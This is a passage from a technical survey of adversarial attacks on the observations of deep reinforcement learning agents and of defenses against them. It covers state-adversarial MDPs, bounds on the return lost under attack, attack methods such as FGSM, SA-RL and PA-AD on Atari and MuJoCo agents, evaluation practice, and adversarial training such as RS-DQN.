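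$$\arg\max_a Q(\hat s,a) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a) \quad \text{for every } \hat s \in B(s).$$

This is the closest counterpart of a robust class label. The Q-values are stable to within $\kappa$ if

$$|Q(\hat s,a) - Q(s,a)| \le \kappa \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ and every } \hat s \in B(s).$$

Stability limits how far the network's outputs move, whether or not those outputs are correct. The return under attack is the expected return when the agent acts on $\hat s$ while the environment responds from $s$. The network's outputs in one state don't determine this return, because it depends on which states the actions lead to.

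### Robust in one sense only

In the two-state example, an agent that ignores its observation and always goes never changes its greedy action. If its network outputs the same numbers for every input, its Q-values are stable too. The agent moves back and forth between A and B and earns no reward, with or without an attack.

Suppose a game has two buttons that do the same thing, and the network gives them values of 10.00 and 9.99. A slight perturbation makes the agent switch buttons. An adversary could cause this switch at every step without lowering the return, so a high return under attack does not require invariance.

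It does not require stable Q-values either, because raising every value by the same amount leaves the greedy action unchanged. Stable Q-values also do not prevent the greedy action from changing when the action gap is as small as in state C of the previous section.

If the greedy action is invariant in every state the agent visits, the agent takes the same actions under attack and earns the same return, though that return may be low. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, trained an agent for the Atari game Freeway and proved that no perturbation within the budget could change any action it took during their test episodes. It scored 30 points with and without an attack, while an ordinary agent scored 34 on clean screens and 0 under attack.

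Stable Q-values guarantee invariance wherever the action gap exceeds $2\kappa$, since the top value can fall by at most $\kappa$ while the runner-up rises by at most $\kappa$. Where the gap is smaller, stability still limits the damage, provided that the values are also accurate. Suppose that $Q = Q^*$ and that a perturbation makes the agent take $a'$ instead of the best action $a^*$. Then $a'$ looked at least as good as $a^*$ under $\hat s$, and neither value moved by more than $\kappa$, so $a'$ is at most $2\kappa$ worse in the true state. By the performance difference identity, losses of this size add up to at most

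$$V^*(s) - V^{\text{attacked}}(s) \le \frac{2\kappa}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\kappa = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss is at most 10. The inequality fails when the values are inaccurate. For example, the agent that always goes has $\kappa = 0$ but loses everything.

### The state-adversarial MDP

Zhang and colleagues formally defined return under attack. Their state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) adds the sets $B(s)$ to an ordinary MDP. The adversary is a function $\nu$ that maps each true state $s$ to an observation $\nu(s)$ in $B(s)$. This function depends only on the current state and does not change over time. The agent draws its action from $\pi(a|\nu(s))$, but the environment transitions from the true state $s$. For example, a car with a GPS error plans its route from the wrong position but moves from its true one, so it can hit a wall. In the older robust MDP, by contrast, the agent sees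 the true state and the adversary alters the transition probabilities.

Suppose first that both the policy and the adversary are fixed. The attacked agent then behaves like an unattacked agent with the combined policy $\pi(a|\nu(s))$, written $\pi \circ \nu$, and ordinary Bellman equations give its value. The strongest adversary against $\pi$, written $\nu^*$, picks the most harmful observation in every state:

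$$V^{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s')\Big].$$

We can start from any guess for the values and apply the right side repeatedly. Each application multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so for a small problem with a known policy, this converges to the exact worst case.

The equation has a minimum over $\hat s$ where the Bellman optimality equation has a maximum over actions, and this is no coincidence. The adversary itself faces an MDP. Its state is the true state $s$, its action is the observation $\hat s$ that it shows, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The next state follows the probabilities

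$$\hat P(s'|s,\hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\,P(s'|s,a),$$

which treat the agent as part of the environment. A large penalty rules out observations outside $B(s)$. Standard MDP theory then guarantees that a strongest adversary exists and that it never needs to randomise. It also means that anyone can train an attacker by reinforcement learning.

The adversary needs to plan ahead because the most harmful flip now is not always part of the most harmful attack. In the two-state example, making A look like B lowered the return to 10. If the adversary can also make B look like A, an attacker that only looks for the lowest-valued action still keeps the agent in A, and the return stays at 10. The strongest adversary lets the agent go from A to B for no reward, then makes B look like A so that the agent goes back, again for no reward, which lowers the return to 0.

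Besides its ordinary Q-value, each action has a worst-case Q-value, which is the expected return after that action when the strongest adversary perturbs all later observations.

| State | Action | $Q^*$ | Worst-case Q-value of the same policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 17.2 | 1 |
| A | go | 18 | 0 |
| B | stay | 20 | 2 |
| B | go | 16.2 | 0 |

In A, the order of the actions reverses between the columns. Both columns correctly predict return, the left for an agent that is never attacked and the right for an agent under constant attack. A network that has learned the right-hand column would be badly wrong about the clean return.

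### When no policy is best

An ordinary MDP always has a policy that is best in every state, and that policy can be deterministic. Zhang and colleagues proved that neither has to be true in an SA-MDP. Their counterexample has three states in a ring, and the agent can stay or move to the next state. Moving earns a reward of 1 in $S_1$, staying earns 1 in $S_2$ and $S_3$, and everything else earns 0, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The adversary can make any state look like any other.

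Without an attack, the agent should move out of $S_1$ and then stay put, which yields a reward of 1 per step and a return of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ from every state. Under attack, this policy earns no reward. The adversary shows $S_2$ when the agent is in $S_1$, so the agent stays, and it shows $S_1$ when the agent is in either of the other states, so the agent moves. The same attack works against every deterministic policy that uses both actions. The only other deterministic policies are the two that always take the same action, whatever state the adversary shows.

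| Policy | Worst-case return from $S_1$ | From $S_2$ | From $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal without attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

No deterministic policy matches the coin toss in all three states. But the coin toss is not the best policy either, because always staying is worth 100 in $S_2$ and $S_3$. A policy that was best everywhere would also have to achieve 100 in those two states. Because the adversary can choose any observation, the policy would have to stay with certainty after every observation. It would then stay in $S_1$ too, where staying is worth 0 and the coin toss is worth 50. So no stationary policy (one that depends only on the current observation) is best in every state.

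A reviewer of the paper noted in the published NeurIPS (2020) reviews that randomising is also known to help in other zero-sum games. If the designer cares about a fixed average over starting states, a finite problem like this one still has a stationary policy that is best for that average. It lacks only a policy that is best from every starting state.

### A bound on the lost return

Even without an optimal policy, one can ask how much return a given policy may lose. The answer of Zhang and colleagues uses the total variation distance $D_{TV}$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If an agent goes left with probability 0.9 under one observation and 0.8 under another, and otherwise goes right, the distance is 0.1. Their theorem is

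$$\max_s\left\{V^\pi(s) - V^{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)\right\} \le \alpha\, \max_s \max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big),$$

$$\alpha = 2R_{\max}\left(1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value that the reward $R$ takes for any transition. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction is $0.99/0.0001 = 9{,}900$, so $\alpha$ is 19,802 times the largest reward.

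If rewards lie between −1 and 1, every return lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only when the distance is below about 0.01. A randomised policy may meet this condition. A greedy policy puts probability 1 on a single action, so the distance is 0 if the greedy action stays the same and 1 if it changes. One flip in one state is enough to raise the right side to 19,802, even if the two actions are equally good. For an agent that acts greedily on Q-values, the theorem thus reduces to the earlier observation that perfect invariance preserves the clean return. The bound does not tighten when flips become rarer or less harmful.

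Another comment in the reviews published by NeurIPS asks whether $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ could be replaced by the much smaller $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. A small example rules this out. An agent earns 1 per step in a good state, but one wrong action sends it permanently to a bad state, where it earns −1 per step, starting with the wrong action itself. On clean observations it never makes the mistake, and its return is 100. Under attack it makes the mistake with probability 0.001 per step, and its return $V$ satisfies

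$$V = 0.999\,(1 + 0.99V) + 0.001 \times (-100),$$

which gives about 81.8. The loss is 18.2, close to the bound of 19.8. The smaller constant would have allowed a loss of only 0.2. So the bound is loose for greedy agents because it measures changes of action by probability and ignores their cost, and a smaller constant would not repair that.

Zhang and colleagues used the theorem to justify a robustness penalty on changes of action. For deep Q-networks, they treated the greedy action as the correct class label, which let them use defences from classification directly.

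### Perturbations that leave the best action unchanged

Whether a policy should act the same way across a whole neighbourhood of states depends on whether the same action is right throughout it. In the ring of three states, the adversary could erase every difference between the states, including the one that determines the right action. Real perturbations are usually far weaker. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argued that these weaker perturbations rarely change what the agent should do, and that robustness and ordinary optimality do not conflict when the right action stays the same.

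They define the intrinsic neighbourhood of a state as the part of $B(s)$ where the best action is the same as in $s$:

$$B^*(s) = \left\{\hat s \in B(s) : \arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s,a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\right\}.$$

The 2024 version assumes that $B^*(s) = B(s)$ in every state. The extended version, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), instead restricts the adversary to $B^*(s)$, which defines an intrinsic state-adversarial MDP (ISA-MDP). In both versions, an optimal robust policy exists. It is the greedy policy of $Q^*$, which is deterministic and stationary.

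In the proof, an agent that is greedy with respect to $Q^*$ takes the same action under every allowed perturbation, so its return under attack is its clean return, $V^*$. Any other stationary policy $\pi$ under an attack $\nu$ acts as the combined policy $\pi\circ\nu$, which is also a policy in the original MDP, so its return cannot exceed $V^*$. The definition assumes that perturbations leave the greedy action unchanged, and the argument depends almost entirely on whether real perturbations do so.

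Li and colleagues support this premise by showing where it can fail. If some perturbation within ε changes the best action, $s$ must lie within ε of a tie, where two actions are equally good, or of a point where $Q^*$ jumps and the best action changes. This is because one action cannot overtake another without a tie in between where $Q^*$ is continuous. Li and colleagues describe the exceptional states as very rare in complex tasks, with a total volume of roughly $\varepsilon^d$ for $d$-dimensional states.

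They prove their result about that volume only for a finite number of tied states, which is very restrictive. Suppose an agent in a unit square should move left in the left half and right in the right half. Every state on the line down the middle is then tied. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, the premise fails within 0.05 of that line, which is 10% of the square. A single tied point would account for only $0.1^2 = 1\%$. In ten dimensions, the same dividing surface still accounts for 10%, while a single point accounts for $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. In any box-shaped state space with two or more dimensions and a continuous $Q^*$, an unbroken border of ties must separate regions with different best actions, so the number of ties can be finite only if one action is best practically everywhere.

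Near such a border the action gap is tiny, so each flip loses little value. By the inequality from the start of this section, if no allowed perturbation moves $Q^*$ by more than $\kappa$, the greedy policy of $Q^*$ loses at most $2\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ under attack, and no other policy can do better than $V^*$. The alignment result therefore still holds approximately when the premise fails only near smooth ties and $\kappa$ is small.

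But an attack can do harm even when the gap is tiny, because small losses add up if the adversary can keep causing the same flip, as in the two-state example with ten times as many decisions. An agent near a border loses little if it soon leaves or if both sides lead to similar futures.

States that look alike but need different actions are a more serious problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, built a small gridworld with a target worth 1 and traps worth −1. They computed the optimal policy exactly and stored it in a table, so the agent used no neural network. The adversary could only report a cell one step up, down, left or right of the true one, but that was enough to keep the agent from the target and make it walk into a trap repeatedly.

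They call this an intrinsic weakness of the policy, rather than of the network that represents it. An ISA-MDP excludes such attacks by definition, because neighbouring cells near a trap need different actions. Its theorem therefore doesn't cover a robot on a narrow bridge or a car whose GPS error is wider than its lane.

The premise is much more plausible for Atari games. With a budget of 1/255 per pixel, an adversary cannot visibly move the ball in Pong, and Li and colleagues show attacked frames from Pong, Freeway and Road Runner in which every object keeps its place and direction. Strictly speaking, $Q^*$ is defined only for states the game can produce, which excludes frames with adversarial noise, but a person would press the same button for the original frame and the attacked one.

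Ordinary deep Q-networks are easy to attack even though they are meant to learn $Q^*$. Li and colleagues attribute this to errors that are small on average but large in a few places. Suppose that states lie between 0 and 1, the adversary's budget is 0.01, and a network is correct everywhere except in 50 slivers, spaced 0.02 apart and each a millionth wide, where it prefers a bad action. The network chooses wrongly in only 0.005% of states, so its clean performance is excellent, but the adversary can reach a sliver from every state.

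They prove that such a Q-function can be arbitrarily close to $Q^*$ on average. If the error is at most a small $\delta$ everywhere, the attackable states in their example shrink to a band around the place where the best action changes, with a width of about $2\varepsilon$ plus a term proportional to $\delta$. By this account, networks can be made less fragile by reducing their worst-case error while keeping $Q^*$ as the target.

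The two goals agree in theory, but there is still a trade-off between them in practice. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained agents on four MuJoCo tasks to maximise either the clean return or the return under the strongest adversary. They then attacked the agents in six ways and recorded the lowest return.

| Task | Clean return, ordinary training | Clean return, robust training | Lowest return, ordinary training | Lowest return, robust training |
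|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

Robust training cut the clean return by 32% to 72%. Li and colleagues attribute this loss to optimization rather than to the robust objective. They argue that a strong adversary creates many mediocre policies where gradient training gets stuck. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment does not isolate it. The alignment theorem assumes a finite set of actions, whereas actions in MuJoCo are continuous forces, and the best force usually changes slightly with any perturbation of the state. Part of the trade-off could therefore come from the robust objective itself.

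The results also show why a percentage drop in return is a poor summary. On Ant, the robustly trained agent lost only 3.4% of its return under the worst attack, but robust training had left its clean return 68% lower than the ordinary agent's.

### Working out the true state

The agents discussed so far act only on their latest observation. That is enough in an ordinary MDP, where the current state contains everything relevant, but an attacked agent no longer sees the current state. Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove that if the adversary follows a fixed rule, the agent faces a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which each true state produces observations with fixed probabilities. The best policy in a POMDP generally depends on the history of observations and actions.

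Memory changes the three-state example completely. Let the agent stay once, whatever it sees, and look at its reward. A reward of 1 means that it is in $S_2$ or $S_3$, where it should keep staying. A reward of 0 means that it is in $S_1$, so it should move once and then stay. This yields 99 from $S_1$ and 100 from the other two states, against any adversary, because the agent never uses the perturbed observations. Always staying yields 0, 100 and 100. The proof that no best policy exists is correct, but it covers only agents without memory. (This agent does need to see its rewards, which a deployed system may not be able to do.)

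In the gridworld, Zhang and colleagues used a POMDP solver to find a policy with eight internal memory states. It earned close to the maximum reward against the same adversary that had driven the optimal policy into traps. However, exact solvers cannot handle problems as large as an Atari game, and the policy is tailored to one adversary, which might change its attack in response. Giving an agent memory does not by itself make it robust. In HalfCheetah, an agent with a recurrent network and ordinary training fell to a reward of −886 under the worst attack, compared with −660 for an agent without a recurrent network.

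An agent can summarise its history as a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to each possible true state. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') \propto P(o|s') \sum_s P(s'|s,a)\,b(s).$$

The sum is the predicted probability that the agent is now in $s'$, and $P(o|s')$ weights it by how likely the adversary is to show $o$ in that state. Suppose the agent in the two-state example considers A and B equally likely, and the adversary disguises A as B half the time but never disguises B. If the agent sees B, the probability that it is really in A is $0.25/(0.25+0.5)$, or one third, and if it sees A, it must be in A.

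Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, make beliefs part of the objective. They object that methods which enforce the same action across similar observations cannot cover every observation in a high-dimensional space, and leave the agent exposed when an attack does succeed. Methods that maximise the worst-case value tend to be too cautious when nobody attacks. Their alternative, the adversarial counterfactual error, is

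$$V(s_o) - U(b),$$

where $V(s_o)$ is the agent's value if its observation $s_o$ is true and nobody interferes, and $U(b)$ is its value under attack, given its belief about the true state. An agent that keeps this difference small avoids situations in which being deceived would be expensive. Crossing open ground might therefore be better than taking a slightly shorter path beside a trap, even if the agent cannot guarantee that its action will stay the same in either place.

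The belief can be only as accurate as the model of the adversary, since the update requires $P(o|s')$. An exact update also requires the transition probabilities, which most deep reinforcement learning agents never learn. Belaire and colleagues therefore minimise a substitute, the sum over time steps of the difference between the reward the agent would expect if its observation were true and the reward it expects given its belief. They prove that this substitute differs from the true error by at most $\gamma K\Xi/(1-\gamma)$, where $K$ is the highest clean value of any state and $\Xi$ bounds the total variation distance between the next state predicted from the observation and the next observation predicted from the belief. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $K$ can be as high as 100, which makes the bound $9{,}900\,\Xi$. The bound is informative only if the two predictions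 are nearly the same, and they may differ greatly when a safe cell and a cell next to a trap look the same.

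## Attacks that flip an action and attacks that lower the return

The strongest adversary against an agent minimises its whole return, but such an adversary is hard to find for a trained neural network. Researchers began with attacks that change a classifier's label and only later built attacks on the return. The choice of attack matters because an agent that performs almost normally under one attack can perform very badly under another with the same perturbation budget.

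### The greedy action as a label

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied FGSM to agents that played four Atari games. FGSM raises a classifier's loss on the correct label, but an Atari screen has no correct label. Huang and colleagues assumed that the agent already played well and used its greedy action $a^*$ as the label. Deep Q-networks posed a further problem. Their choice of action is constant almost everywhere and then jumps, so its gradient is nearly always zero. Huang and colleagues therefore put the Q-values through a softmax and attacked the resulting probabilities $p_a$:

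$$L = -\log p_{a^*}, \qquad p_a = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}.$$

The gradient of this loss shows which wrong action the attack favours:

$$\nabla_s L = \sum_a p_a\left[\nabla_s Q(s,a) - \nabla_s Q(s,a^*)\right].$$

The attack's gradient weights each non-greedy action by its softmax probability. In state C from the earlier example, with Q-values of 10.0, 9.9 and 2.0, action 2 has a weight of 47.5% and action 3 a weight of 0.02%. Unless the gradients of the Q-values differ enormously in size, the attack pushes the agent towards action 2, which lowers the expected return by 0.1, and almost never towards action 3, which lowers it by 8. The easiest flip is often the one that lowers the return least.

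Even so, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.001 often cut the return by half or more. That is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary 256-level image, so saving the altered frame in that format would erase the perturbation. The attacker would have to change the pixel values just before they enter the network. When the budget was measured with a different norm, which allows large changes to a few pixels, the best perturbation in one Pong frame drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. Perturbations computed on one network also worked on others trained for the same game, though less well.

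Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, used the same kind of loss against a Pong agent whose network outputs action probabilities and an estimate of the state's value. The agent has six actions, but they have only three distinct effects: up, down and nothing. Flipping the agent's choice between two actions with the same effect would count as a successful attack on a classifier, but it does not lower the agent's return.

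Kos and Song also studied when to attack, a question that does not arise when classifying separate photographs. Perturbing every tenth frame took about 125 perturbations per episode and did little harm. Perturbing only the frames where the estimated state value exceeded a threshold took about 120 and did far more harm, presumably because the agent was about to score in those frames. However, state value is only a rough guide to how much a mistake lowers the expected return. States C and D both have a value of 10, but the least harmful flip lowers the expected return by 0.1 in C and by 9 in D.

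### Pushing towards the worst action

Pattanaik and colleagues objected that lowering the probability of the best action does not necessarily raise the probability of the worst one. They defined an attack as a perturbation that makes the agent more likely to take the action with the lowest Q-value, $a_w$, so their attacker instead minimises the loss $-\log p_{a_w}$.

Their attack computes the gradient of this loss and tries many random step lengths along it. For each candidate observation, it looks up the action the agent would take and the Q-value of that action in the true state, then keeps the candidate with the lowest value. On two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill, this reduced the return more than Huang and colleagues' attack did.

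The comparison does not show that the new loss caused the improvement, because checking each candidate against the Q-values seems to have mattered at least as much as aiming for the worst action. Pattanaik and colleagues also tested random sampling, which uses no gradient but keeps the most harmful candidate, and it too beat Huang and colleagues' attack. Following the gradient of the new loss without comparing candidates did worse than random sampling.

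*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) later compared attacks that flip an action with attacks that lower the return, using deep Q-networks on seven Atari games. The figures are average scores over 1,000 episodes, with attack budgets between 0.0002 and 0.001.

| Game | Clean | Random noise | Away from the best action | Towards the worst action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 96 | 95 | 53 | 88 |
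| Pong | 21 | 21 | −10 | 14 |
| Road Runner | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 5,765 |
| Freeway | 34 | 34 | 12 | 15 |
| Seaquest | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 | 6,468 |
| Alien | 1,623 | 1,650 | 819 | 938 |
| Tutankham | 227 | 221 | 30 | 88 |

The worst-action attack did more damage only on Road Runner. One likely reason is that the worst action is the hardest to reach. In state C, an attacker must close a difference of 8 to make action 3 look best, but only 0.1 for action 2. If the budget is too small for the larger change, the attack may not flip the action, while a long series of flips that need only small changes can still ruin an episode. The network's values for losing actions may also be wrong, so the action with the lowest estimate may not be the worst. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

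### Critics and changes in the action distribution

When actions are continuous, the attacker cannot list them and pick the worst. It can instead follow the gradient of a critic's Q-value through the policy. Starting from the true state $s^0$, each step moves the observation in a direction that lowers

$$Q\left(s^0, \pi(s^k)\right),$$

where $s^k$ is the observation after $k$ steps. The policy sees the perturbed observation, but the critic judges the resulting action in the true state, because that is where the action takes effect. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues noticed that Pattanaik and colleagues had computed the gradient of $Q(s^k, \pi(s^k))$, which judges the action as if the false observation were true. The corrected version was more successful.

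If the critic used in this attack gives wrong values, or values that change sharply when the action changes slightly, it misdirects the attack and the agent appears more robust than it is. Many agents also have a critic that estimates only the value of a state. Searching for the observation with the lowest state value doesn't help, because an observation that represents a bad situation doesn't necessarily make the agent act badly.

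Zhang and colleagues proposed two attacks that avoid this problem. Their Robust Sarsa attack trains a new critic on the finished agent's play, with a penalty that keeps the critic's values steady under small changes of action. Their maximal action difference attack uses no critic. It searches for the observation that moves the agent's action distribution as far as possible from the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the usual Gaussian policies, this amounts to moving the average action as far as possible relative to the policy's own randomness. Errors in a critic can't affect this attack, but like the classifier-style attack, it measures the size of a change without measuring how much the change lowers the return.

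### Adversaries trained by reinforcement learning

All of these attacks treat each time step separately, although the most harmful attack may require planning ahead. The adversary faces its own MDP, so it can learn to plan through ordinary reinforcement learning. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained a network that receives the true state, outputs a perturbation within the budget and earns the negative of the agent's reward. The method, later called SA-RL, needs no access to the agent's weights.

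In tests on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward by moving forward, the Robust Sarsa attack made the robot nearly stop and reduced its return from 5,687 to 268. The learned adversary made it walk the wrong way, which reduced its return to −872.

SA-RL works much less well on Atari games, because its network has to output a whole image. An agent that sees four frames of 84 by 84 pixels has 28,224 inputs to perturb, but at most 18 actions to choose from. Sun and colleagues used this difference in PA-AD. Against an agent that takes greedy actions, a "director" trained with reinforcement learning picks the action to trick the agent into taking. A gradient search then looks for an observation that gives this action the largest lead over the others, just as in a targeted attack on an image classifier.

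PA-AD lowered the average score more than any other attack on all seven games in the table above, though only slightly more on Seaquest. The score fell to −21, the lowest possible, in Pong and to 0 in Road Runner and Tutankham. Sun and colleagues prove that an optimal director yields the strongest possible adversary, but the proof assumes that the search for each observation succeeds perfectly. In practice, the director and the search are both approximate, so a stronger attack may exist.

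### Measured robustness depends on the attack

In Li and colleagues' 2025 comparison of ordinary and robust training, the six attacks damaged the standard agents to very different degrees. The figures are average returns, and all attacks on a given task have the same budget.

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,081 | 4,662 | 5,048 | 5,381 |
| Random noise | 2,923 | 4,628 | 4,463 | 5,329 |
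| Critic-guided | 2,035 | 4,584 | 3,281 | 4,696 |
| Maximal action difference | 1,763 | 4,507 | 918 | 1,768 |
| Robust Sarsa | 756 | 1,062 | 1,049 | 1,097 |
| SA-RL | 79 | 719 | −213 | −1,398 |
| PA-AD | 823 | 336 | −69 | −3,107 |

Random noise lowers the Hopper agent's return by about 5%, the action-change attack by 43% and SA-RL by 97%. The Ant agent's return falls by 1% under noise, by 67% under the action-change attack, and to far below zero under both learned adversaries. These agents have policy networks trained with PPO, so the table isn't direct evidence about Q-networks, but the Atari scores of Sun and colleagues show a similar spread.

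An evaluator who tests only the attack that changes an agent's actions most can mistake an undefended agent for a robust one. The clearest example is Walker2d, where the agent keeps 97% of its return under that attack but only 7% under PA-AD.

No single attack is enough to measure robustness. On Hopper, the agent keeps ten times as much return under PA-AD as under SA-RL, but on Ant, PA-AD is the much stronger attack. A learned adversary can also fail because its training went badly. In the Atari experiments of Sun and colleagues, the Freeway agent kept its clean score of 34 under SA-RL. That result alone would suggest perfect robustness, but the classifier-style attack cut the same agent's score to 12.

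The return under any attack is an upper bound on the return under the strongest adversary, and better attacks can only lower that bound, even for defended agents. Zhang and colleagues trained an Ant agent with a robustness penalty, and it still collected 2,511 under SA-RL, the strongest attack at the time. PA-AD later reduced its return to −1,296. A sensible evaluation therefore runs several attacks, including more than one learned adversary with well-tuned settings, and reports the lowest return.

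### How strong a training adversary may be

The strongest attack is the right choice for testing an agent but may be a poor choice for training. In adversarial training of a classifier, every perturbed image comes with its correct label, so the network receives useful feedback even when it misclassifies all of them. An agent's feedback depends on its actions, so if the adversary always keeps it from the goal, it never receives the reward it needs to improve. Some attacks also hide so much information that even a perfectly adapted agent would fail. This is rarely a problem with small image perturbations, since people can still recognise most of the altered images.

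Schott and colleagues propose reward-preserving attacks, whose strength varies from state to state. Let $Q^{\xi}(s,a)$ be the value of an action for an agent that has adapted as well as possible to an attack $\xi$, and let $Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a)$ be the same quantity for the strongest attack within the budget. The attack preserves a share $\alpha$ of the reward if

$$Q^{\xi}(s,a) \ge Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[Q^*(s,a) - Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a)\right].$$

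If an action is worth 20 without an attack and 10 under the strongest one, then $\alpha = 0.7$ allows only attacks that leave a value of at least 17 achievable. Setting $\alpha = 0$ allows every attack within the budget, and $\alpha = 1$ allows only those that do not lower the achievable value.

The right attack strength depends on the agent's alternatives. If the agent can avoid a narrow bridge with little loss of return, a strong attack on the bridge teaches it to take another route. If the bridge is the only route, the attack has to stay weak enough for the agent to cross. Roughly, an agent trained this way should switch to a safer action when the gain in worst-case value exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss in clean value. For $\alpha = 0.7$ that factor is about 2.3, so clean value counts for more than worst-case value.

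For a neural network, nobody knows the optimal values in this definition, so Schott and colleagues replace them with estimates for a slightly outdated copy of the agent. A critic learns to predict that copy's return for each size of perturbation, and the attacker looks for the largest size that still preserves the required share. It then samples sizes around this limit, mostly smaller ones, so that the critic keeps training on varied examples. An ordinary critic-guided attack sets the direction of the perturbation.

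They fine-tuned an already competent HalfCheetah agent with this method. Agents trained against perturbations of one fixed size became robust mainly near that size, and training with large fixed sizes badly reduced their performance without attacks. Training with random sizes gave broader protection. The agent trained with $\alpha = 0.7$ did best overall, with higher returns than the agents trained on random sizes, both with and without attacks.

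This result is promising, but it covers only one task, and the test attack was critic-guided, like the training attack. On HalfCheetah, a standard agent scored 3,281 points under Li and colleagues' critic-guided attack but below zero under SA-RL, so the $\alpha = 0.7$ agent might do much worse against a learned adversary such as SA-RL.

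## Adversarial training that protects the greedy action

The simplest way to adversarially train an agent is to attack it while it learns. The attack perturbs some or all of the agent's observations, and the agent acts on them and learns from them as ordinary experience. Zhang and colleagues tried this in 2020 and found that it mostly failed. Their alternative for deep Q-networks treats the greedy action as a label and penalises the network when a perturbation could change that action.

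### Training on perturbed observations

Zhang and colleagues used four Atari games to compare a standard deep Q-network with one trained with half of its frames under attack. They tested both with a ten-step PGD attack that could change each pixel by at most 1/255.

| Game | Clean score, standard | Clean score, trained under attack | Attacked score, standard | Attacked score, trained under attack |
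|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 10 | −21 | −21 |
| Freeway | 34 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 1,126 | 56 | 9 |
| Road Runner | 45,534 | 22,944 | 0 | 14 |

Training under attack lowered the clean score in every game and gave practically no protection. The damage was worse with PPO on MuJoCo, where Hopper's clean return fell from 3,168 to 174 when the attack covered half of the training steps, and to 6 when it covered all of them.

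A poor choice of attack may explain part of the PPO result. PPO learns no Q-values, so the training attack searched for the observation with the lowest state value, which doesn't necessarily lead to a harmful action. But the approach also did badly with DDPG, an actor-critic method whose critic learns Q-values. With half of the steps under attack, DDPG's return under the strongest test attack fell on three of five tasks (on Hopper from 606 to 41) and rose slightly on the other two. In 2025, however, Li and colleagues made MuJoCo agents much more robust by training them against a strong adversary, although the agents' clean return fell sharply.

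Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to the differences between reinforcement learning and supervised learning, which mean that a technique that works in one needs a fresh justification in the other. That is true but general. A more specific likely cause is the lack of useful feedback described in the previous section, since a Pong agent that misses every ball under attack has few examples of good play to learn from.

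A perturbation can also change the right answer. Suppose that in the two-state example the adversary always makes A look like B, and that the replay buffer holds the same number of "stay" steps from each state. The network always receives the same observation, with a reward of 1 half the time and 2 the other half, so its value for staying settles at $1.5/(1-0.9) = 15$. For an agent that always stays, the correct values are 10 in A and 20 in B, so the estimate is wrong in both. Such confusion should be rare on Atari at a budget of 1/255, so the lack of useful feedback seems the more likely cause there.

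### A separate network for choosing actions

Fischer, Mirman and colleagues (2019) introduced RS-DQN in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The method trains two networks side by side. The Q-network learns only from unperturbed states, with the ordinary temporal-difference loss. A second network $S$, the student, learns to pick the same actions as the Q-network and chooses all the agent's actions, both during training and afterwards.

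Only the student receives adversarial training. For each state $s$ in a batch, the Q-network supplies the greedy action $a^*$, PGD finds a perturbed state $\hat s$ that makes the student less likely to choose its own preferred action, and the student's loss is

$$L_S = -\log \text{softmax}\big(S(\hat s)\big)_{a^*}, \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a Q(s,a).$$

This is the training method of Mądry and colleagues, with the Q-network supplying the labels. The labels change as the Q-network improves, but each state has exactly one label at any moment.

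Fischer and colleagues give two reasons for separating the student from the Q-network. Earlier attempts at adversarial training on the Q-network itself had severely hurt its performance, and methods for training certifiably robust classifiers were not straightforward to apply to the Q-learning loss. Using two networks leaves the Q-network's loss unchanged. With enough random exploration, the Q-network's values should approach $Q^*$ whatever the student does, although the convergence theorems that suggest this do not cover deep networks.

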